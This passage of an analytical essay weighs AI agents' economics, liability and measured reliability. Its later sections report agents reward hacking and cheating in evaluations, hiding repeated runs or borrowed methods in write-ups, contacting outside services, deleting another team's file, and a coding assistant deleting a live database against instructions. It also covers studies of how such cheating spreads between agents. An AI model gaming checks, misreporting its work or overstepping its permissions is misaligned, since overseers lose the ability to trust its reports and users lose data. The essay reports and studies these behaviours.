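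Customers do seem ready to switch. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). If Anthropic left the market and most of its customers switched to other developers, the use of agents would not fall much. But every developer can make this argument, and they cannot all be more careful than the others. Even if it justifies staying in the market, it does not justify poor monitoring or weak containment.

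### Rivalry between companies and states

Bengio and colleagues think the same rivalry leads everyone to a worse result. To see how, suppose two companies each decide whether to pause work on dangerous agents. With invented numbers, the value of each outcome to one company might be:

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 8 | 2 |
| **It continues** | 10 | 4 |

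The company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets 4, although each would have got 8 if both had paused. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misunderstands the danger. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the only solution to such a game is global coordination.

The outcome could change if the company's leaders were worried enough about agents that continuing alone was worth only 6 to them. They would then prefer to pause if their rival paused, and would continue only for fear that it would not. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described roughly this preference when they said they would favour a slowdown that others joined. An agreement would be much easier to keep in this second game, because each company would need proof that the other had stopped, but neither would need the threat of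 punishment to stop. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a company is playing, since a company in the first game would also gain from appearing cooperative.

Competition also affects what companies build. If two AI travel agents are equally accurate and one asks for permission before every payment, a busy customer may prefer the one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues argue that commercial and military rivalry favors more autonomous systems, which they consider more dangerous. A customer who has paid for the wrong flight might prefer the permission requests, so the effect should be strongest where errors are rare or harm someone other than the customer.

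Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in today's money. A company with a 1 percent chance of capturing 1 percent of that would have an expected gain of $1 trillion. An investor who believed the estimate could reasonably keep funding the development of agents through many years of disappointing products.

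Governments also put pressure on companies because they want a military advantage. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute to put off some customers. A government can therefore make it expensive for a company to restrict how its models are used, but Anthropic refused anyway, so commercial incentives don't determine everything a company does.

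Bengio and colleagues compare the AI race to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war to gain an advantage. There is some hope in the comparison, because both governments made concessions once they saw how close they were to war. Companies and states may be slower to make concessions over AI if the danger is less visible or they disagree about whether it exists.

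That disagreement could last for psychological reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers may play down risks because they want to think well of themselves or stand to gain money or power. This is plausible but hard to test, and critics known for pessimism have a similar reason to overlook good news, so it is better to judge the arguments on their merits.

### Harm that other people pay for

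Rivalry can be good for customers. External harm is a problem even when a company has no rivals and its customers are happy, because neither the company nor its customers pay for the damage. The break-even rule for delegating a task can take this into account. Keep *p*, *B*, *L* and *c* as before (the chance of success, its benefit, the firm's loss from a failure and the running cost), and let *E* be the external harm from each failure. Then:

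society's average gain = *pB* − (1 − *p*)(*L* + *E*) − *c*

In the earlier example, where *B* is £100, *L* is £50, *c* is £10 and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, the firm gains an average of £30 per task. If each failure also does £200 of damage to other people, those people lose an average of £80 per task, and society as a whole loses £50.

The firm will continue as long as the agent succeeds more than 40 percent of the time. Society gains only when:

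*p* > (*L* + *E* + *c*) / (*B* + *L* + *E*) = 260 / 350 ≈ 74%

An agent with a success rate between 40 and 74 percent therefore makes money for the firm while leaving society worse off. The size of this gap depends on the external harm:

| External harm per failure | Firm's gain at 60% success | Society's gain at 60% success | Success rate society needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £30 | £30 | 40% |
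| £75 | £30 | £0 | 60% |
| £200 | £30 | −£50 | 74% |
| £1,000 | £30 | −£370 | 92% |

The firm's gain is the same in every row, which is why its accounts reveal nothing about the harm.

Courts can reduce the gap by making the firm pay for the damage, and they don't have to catch every case. In the £200 example, the firm would stop using the agent if it expected to pay more than 37.5 percent of the damage, because that would wipe out its £30 gain. If victims recovered their losses after only one failure in four, the firm would pay an average of £20 per task and still gain £10, so it would continue using the agent.

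How often victims would succeed depends partly on whether they can find out whose agent harmed them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists agents built by other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the householder that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

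Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace a contract or a payment to the owners. This would help less against break-ins, because an agent can enter somebody else's network without a certificate. In the Hugging Face case, the responsible company was identified only because OpenAI examined its own records.

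Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about ordinary commerce. An agent usually deals with a business through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program may make requests of another. A pizza restaurant could set its API to reject any order for a thousand pizzas. A business that uses an agent under its own name can also be identified and held liable. When Air Canada's customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, a tribunal held the airline liable. External harm should therefore be a smaller problem when a known company makes a bad sale than when an agent damages a stranger's computers.

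But even a perfect liability law would leave the worst harms mostly external, because a court can't collect more than a company has. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If one of its agents did $1 trillion of damage, that would cover less than 15 percent of it. Insurance might not cover the rest. Anthropic itself warns that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

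Share prices are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. An investor who agreed might still buy shares in AI companies, because they could pay very well if humanity survives, and every investment would be worthless if it doesn't.

### Spending already committed

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

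A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due over the next year. Anthropic has enough cash to manage, and its revenue is still growing quickly. But with these obligations it needs a lot of growth, and a long pause would be very expensive.

The commitments also change which agents are worth running. A company that must pay for a data centre even if it sits idle will ignore that cost when deciding whether to run one more task. Suppose this lowers the running cost in the earlier example from £10 to £2, the price of the electricity. The company would then keep any agent that succeeds more than 35 percent of the time, instead of 40 percent. This is rational, and it means an agent can stay in use even if it could never have justified building the data centre.

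Desai and Riedl find a similar motive behind the industry's enthusiasm for agents. Generative AI had not yet produced a clear economic payoff, and supporters presented agents as a quicker way to earn a return on the billions that companies had already invested. The pressure to build a profitable product could therefore come from that investment, even without demand from customers.

But most of these commitments are to computers, which can be used for other things. The same data centre could run Scientist AI, or a model that reads medical scans. Anthropic has to sell a great deal of AI to pay what it owes its suppliers, but it doesn't have to sell agents unless customers won't pay enough for anything else. This makes it easier to redirect the industry than to shrink it.

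### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Competition favours good products only if buyers can recognise them. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell the difference. The same could happen with agents.

Suppose a careful developer's agent is worth £70 per task to a customer and costs £45 to provide, because the developer tests it thoroughly. A careless developer's agent is worth £10 and costs £5. A customer who can't tell them apart, and who thinks each is equally likely, will pay at most the average value of £40. The careful developer would lose £5 on every task, so it leaves the market. Customers eventually realise that only the careless agent is left and pay no more than £10 for it, but its developer can still make a profit. The remaining agent creates £5 of value per task after costs, compared with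 the £25 the careful developer's agent would have created.

Some buyers appear to be struggling to control their AI spending and supervise their agents. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Menlo Ventures found that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns of "human in the loop theater", in which people who are supposed to approve an agent's work do so without properly checking it. A company that does this pays for supervision but learns very little about how well its agent works.

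Some buyers do learn from their mistakes and leave, though. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by late 2027 because of unclear returns and weak risk controls. Microsoft has cut its internal spending on Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. It moved its employees to its own product, GitHub Copilot, so the cut hurt Anthropic but not AI tools in general. Buyers' mistakes can sustain a bad agent for a while, but they probably can't explain years of rapid growth across the whole market.

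### So-so automation

An agent can also work as advertised and still do society little good. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that replaces workers with little gain in productivity. When automation makes production much cheaper, customers have more money to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere. So-so automation saves too little to create much new work. Self-service checkouts are an example, because much of what the shop saves in wages comes from having its customers scan the groceries.

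Suppose a clerk costs a company £5 for each call she answers, and an agent can answer it equally well for £4.80. The company saves 20p by replacing her. If she immediately finds a job where her work is worth just as much, society gains 20p too. But suppose she can't find one, and values her extra free time at £2. She is then £3 worse off for each call, and society loses £2.80. The company has no reason to count her loss when it decides whether to save the 20p.

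Developers can reply that automation often starts out so-so and improves. If the agent's cost fell fourfold each year, it would answer the same call for 30p after two years, saving £4.70. The clerk might still be worse off, but there would be far more money to compensate her or employ other people. So-so automation is therefore a better objection to replacing workers too early than to developing agents. The objection would be stronger if costs stopped falling or agents needed ever more supervision.

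These mechanisms could reinforce one another. In one fictional scenario, a technology company buys an architecture firm, dismisses nearly all its architects and sells designs through a chatbot. A property developer loves the attractive pictures and the low price. His new apartment building has no boiler room, windows that let in too much summer heat and ventilation that causes mould. He still makes a larger profit than he would have with human architects, while his tenants pay the bills and can't easily move because of a housing shortage. The technology company loses money on every design, but investors cover the losses in the hope that it will dominate the market. Other industries copy it, and the experts who could have corrected the mistakes gradually disappear.

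The scenario is presented as very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would demand regulation. It also requires investors who tolerate years of losses, customers who pass the costs on and victims who have nowhere else to go. Each of these exists in some markets, but all three are less likely to occur together everywhere. The scenario is still useful for showing that a mediocre product need not fail, since the person who chose this one made money from it.

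### From investment to feasible agents

Money may also help make agents better than mediocre. In 2024 Lazar acknowledged that language models could not yet plan well enough to power agents that work reliably without supervision in high-stakes settings. He still thought people should expect highly autonomous agents in the near to medium term, because "billions of dollars and the most talented researchers in AI" were going into the same effort.

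This inference is reasonable but not certain. Investment pays for experiments and suggests that well-informed people expect success. But investors can all make the same mistake, and some problems stay unsolved for a long time despite heavy investment, as self-driving cars did. Lazar himself wrote that success was not guaranteed. Events have since mostly supported his inference, at least for programming and mathematics, where agents can now complete long projects by themselves. There is less evidence that anyone can leave an agent unsupervised when the stakes are high.

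Lazar's argument is about feasibility, and is no reason to think that highly autonomous agents would be good for people. It also applies to other kinds of AI. If money and talent can make agents work, they might do the same for Scientist AI, which has had very little of either. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million, an amount that Anthropic's operating expenses exceed in less than two days. Comparing today's agents with today's alternatives therefore mostly shows how much funding each has received.

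### What revenue can and cannot prove

A customer who pays £1,000 for an agent presumably expects at least £1,000 of benefit. Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that its customers expected to gain billions of dollars from its products. It is weaker evidence that they did gain, since some were experimenting, some misjudged the product and at least one reportedly didn't know how much it was spending. Repeat purchases by customers who check the results would be stronger evidence of actual benefit than first purchases.

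Surveys differ on how many companies have benefited from AI. McKinsey found that 37 percent of organisations reported some effect on earnings, the same as a year earlier. Boston Consulting Group found that nearly half of companies were getting meaningful value from AI, up from roughly 5 percent in 2025. The surveys used different measures of benefit, and both covered AI in general rather than agents specifically. Both consultancies sell advice about AI. Even the lower figure is too high for AI to be useless to its buyers, although most organisations in that survey did not report any effect on earnings.

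Revenue can overstate the benefit to society when customers use agents against one another. If two companies each spend £1 million on agents to win the same customers, the developer earns £2 million and the companies may end up with the same share of customers as before. Genewein and colleagues foresee this in computer security, where cheaper AI would encourage both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. Each defender's spending would be sensible, but much of it would go on protection from other people's agents.

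Revenue can also understate the benefit. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its customers kept that money. Only 2 percent of American households pay for generative AI, according to figures that Desai and Riedl cite, while many more people use it for free. When agents solve a famous mathematical problem, everyone can use the published solution. External benefits like these should count as much as external harm. If each success in the £200 example also brought other people £100 of benefit, society's loss of £50 per task would become a gain of £10.

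Revenue figures don't measure these effects, because nobody pays for them. A law that made companies pay for the harm their agents cause would provide better evidence. Agents that remained profitable under it would probably be worth having, and those that had been profitable only because other people paid for the damage would have to improve or leave the market. This test would not work for agents that could cause a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

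## How useful and reliable agents are

Revenue is only indirect evidence of what AI agents accomplish. Giving agents work and grading the results is more direct. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns AI research, because the companies that build agents also use them heavily and have started to publish figures.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them without human help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

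Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The overall success rate can therefore change just because researchers delegate different tasks. If they went from delegating equal numbers of these two tasks to delegating four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise from 52 to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that such a change may explain part of the rise since March. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate.

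An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out unclear ones. It has since changed its method, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but both reports suggest that agents are much more useful to someone who is available to correct them.

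Agents that usually fail on their own can still be worth having, and OpenAI's researchers seem to think theirs are. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at OpenAI's list prices for customers. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent, answering a hypothetical question, would trade 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

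People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools are now obsolete, and METR had newer data on "how AI accelerates software developers" by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The trial is still a good reason to prefer controlled experiments to surveys, and none of OpenAI's figures comes from a controlled experiment.

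Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, which is easier than finishing it unaided. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The assessment makes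 it likely that agents help Anthropic a good deal, but readers outside the company can't check how much.

### More code without much faster progress

In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

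AI was writing over 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them repeatedly.

These findings are compatible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and agents make that part *s* times as fast. Then:

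overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes 30 percent of the time and becomes five times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.32 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast. If people spent an extra 10 percent of the original project time checking the agents' code, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.32 to 1.16 times. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit, since agents can propose experiments faster than a company can run them.

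Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. His remark may not contradict the October report. Agents might have become more useful since then, or they might have been sustaining all along a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. But Kavukcuoglu has an obvious interest in describing his company's technology as powerful, and he gave no new measurement to replace the one in the report.

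*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the disagreement between laboratories may therefore come more from differences in their measurement methods than from differences in their agents.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics provides much clearer evidence that AI can be useful. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions it briefly in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mathematicians had long wanted this result, as they had the Navier–Stokes solution.

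When a machine checks a proof, the reliability of the system that found it hardly matters. Even if Claude had first produced a thousand faulty proofs, the Lean software would have rejected them with little effort. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, but that is much easier than checking a long proof by hand.

Without such a check, people have to do more of the checking themselves. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that faster AI research could create similar checking work for AI laboratories. These errors were found quickly, perhaps because famous problems attract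 a lot of expert attention. A routine report that an agent writes for one busy manager might not get that scrutiny.

### Research that needs judgement

Most research can't be judged simply valid or invalid, as a proof can. Two studies from 2026 examined whether agents could carry out a whole AI research project, from choosing an approach to writing up the results. In both, the agents fell well short of the human researchers.

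The first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training a model after it has learned to predict text. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips but no internet access, so it couldn't look up the answer.

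On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded gains outside the task, the figure dropped to 15 percent. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' write-ups suggested otherwise. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better because scores vary at random. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by about one point around the average, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above it. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats at all.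 A researcher who used either agent would have had to reconstruct the experiments to discover that there was little to report.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original SDPO, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

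However, this was a hard test. Epoch AI compared each agent with a human project that it chose after the project had succeeded, and most human projects don't succeed as well as SDPO did. The comparison does not show how a human team would have done with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer. Owen and Bye also emphasise that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

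Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a performance score to evaluate an agent's work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running the model Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing, and full access to a computer and the internet. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

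One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed approaches similar to those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Each spent less than half of its model budget, despite encouragement to use the rest.

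The agents were poor at acting on criticism, even when it was reasonable. They sent their papers to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the same problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the existing findings when they should have designed better experiments.

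Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, so they can't estimate how often agents would fail at research in general. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the scores were low and the reviewers were confident, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different program produced nearly all the same failures. Blind review has problems too. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

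Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI training tools, had several models try to train a small language model faster. It found large differences in how well the models chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The best solutions combined techniques similar to published ones. Such work can be very valuable commercially, since most engineering consists of combining known methods well, but it gives less support to forecasts that agents will take over AI research entirely.

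### How to measure reliability

None of these studies shows whether an agent would do equally well if somebody ran it again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measure reliability separately from average accuracy. They borrow four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a failure |
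|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost | An agent approves a refund in the morning and refuses the same one in the afternoon |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail or details change | An agent can cancel a subscription but not "end my plan" |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence indicates how likely it is to succeed | An agent is 95 percent sure of an answer that is wrong |
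| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are | An agent deletes a file it should only have read |

To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its score for that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of Narayanan's two kinds of agent with 70 percent accuracy, the one that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks scores 1, while the one that has a 70 percent chance of success at every task scores 0.16. An agent that fails at everything would also score 1, so a buyer needs to look at accuracy too.

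Robustness compares accuracy under difficult conditions with ordinary accuracy. If an agent's success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent when the researchers interrupt its tools, it scores 60/80, or 0.75. For predictability, the agent states how confident it is in each answer, as a number *c* between 0 and 1. The outcome *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is:

predictability = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

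Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time but always reports 90 percent confidence. It scores 0.67. If it always reported 60 percent confidence instead, it would score 0.76 without succeeding any more often. Accurate confidence reports help people decide which answers to check.

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Across 15 models released over 24 months, it improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The leading developers' models had similar scores, so customers couldn't have solved the problem by switching suppliers.

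Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because one catastrophe can matter more than many good runs. Their safety score multiplies the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of a violation, then subtracts the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits a severe one in 1 percent. If a severe violation meant deleting a company's records, most people would much prefer the first agent.

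These measurements come from only two benchmarks, which can't represent everything people use agents for, and from models that developers have since replaced. They exclude attacks by design, including the hidden instructions that worry Lazar. Part of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same steps each time, so an agent with two good ways to solve a problem may score lower. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving that part out for creative work.

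Reliability has grown slowly, but its growth may speed up. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 50 to 70 percent, its outcome consistency rises from 0 to just 0.16. At a success rate of 90 percent, consistency is 0.64, and at 99 percent it is 0.96. Consistency can therefore lag behind accuracy for a long time and then catch up quickly. Agents may not reach 99 percent on difficult work, but this pattern is a good reason not to project the trend of the past two years far into the future.

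### Agents that cheat

*Reward hacking* is a more serious problem than an agent failing and admitting it. An agent that reward hacks satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The attack on Hugging Face began with this kind of cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute counted attempts to break the rules or go beyond the task, such as searching for published answers or attacking a system that wasn't a target. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 percent of runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs), according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The models did not always admit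 what they had done when researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case.

In one run, the institute had set up the task incorrectly, so the model couldn't complete it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alarm. It did no damage. But an assistant can also face an impossible task in ordinary work, such as finding a file that no longer exists or booking a seat on a full flight.

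In December, a much larger comparison appeared, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often each of 20 models cheats in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, wrote the scenarios and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

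| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. This counts against the claim that agents are inherently untrustworthy, because some developers have evidently found ways to reduce cheating greatly. Google's two models also cheat at very different rates, so a company's name is a poor guide to how often a particular agent cheats. A customer who chose the cheapest or fastest model without checking its cheating rate might get one that cheats most of the time.

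Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could reach 4 percent by cheating occasionally in many of them, or by cheating every time in one and never in the rest. A model that cheated in only one scenario would be much easier to use safely, provided somebody knew which one to avoid. A low average is also less reassuring if an agent does a lot of work, since at 0.8 percent it would cheat about eight times in 1,000 similar tasks. Real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, or different ones, so the rates are not forecasts for a particular business.

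Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code just to pass it, which the instructions prohibited.

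Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could open a file listing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33 percent) cheated, although the file was still empty, so they had no one to imitate.

The cause was a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated, up from 7 percent without it. The sentence was an ordinary, accurate description of how the work would be assessed, and a manager could easily write it without realizing its effect.

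Imitation had a separate and larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

The tasks all had a built-in fault that made honest work fail the test, so the percentages would probably be lower on well-designed tasks. But the experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a problem that appears when they share their work. That gives some support to Davenport's concern about large groups. It also suggests limiting what agents see of one another's work and finding faulty tests before the agents do, which would be less drastic than banning such groups.

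### Where checking is cheap

Formal proofs are the best example of work with a quick check that is hard to fool. Speeding up a program comes close, because a computer can measure the program's speed and confirm that its output hasn't changed. Even an agent that often fails is worth using for such work.

However, agents can also learn to exploit an automatic score that is easy to run. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on a single chip. As the title indicates, Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result and exploited loopholes in the rules. Such a score therefore works best alongside a second check that the agent can't see, such as a hidden set of images, and an occasional look at how the agent got its result.

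### Where checking is costly

Other work takes nearly as long to check as to do. Suppose a research task would take a person three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes, checking the result takes another 30, and if the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. Applying OpenAI's success rates to this invented case gives the following averages:

| Agent's success rate | Average human time with a 30-minute check | Average human time with a 90-minute check |
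|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 3 h 4 min | 4 h 4 min |
| 25% (code for running and serving models) | 3 h | 4 h |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 2 h 22 min | 3 h 22 min |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1 h 23 min | 2 h 23 min |

If checking the agent's work is quick, the improvement between March and October turns a slight loss of time into a saving of about a fifth. If checking is slow, the agent still wastes time in October except on tasks it is particularly good at. This calculation slightly understates agents' usefulness, because a failed attempt may contain useful work and a quick correction can often fix it. It overstates their usefulness if the person doesn't notice a failure, as could easily have happened with the reports in Epoch AI's test.

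Making an agent more honest could therefore be as valuable as making it more capable. If its reports clearly identified which results it had repeated and which ideas it had borrowed, the 90-minute check might take 30 minutes, and an agent with a 46 percent success rate would begin to save time without any improvement in that rate.

Some checks also require physical experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. An agent can suggest fifty chemical compounds in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make and test them.

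### Where one failure cannot be undone

When a mistake is permanent, an agent's average performance matters much less than its worst run. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They contrast such agents with safety-critical engineering, where one strict standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000.

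Nobody could establish that figure for an agent with the usual kind of benchmark. If a system completes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is approximately:

3 / *n*

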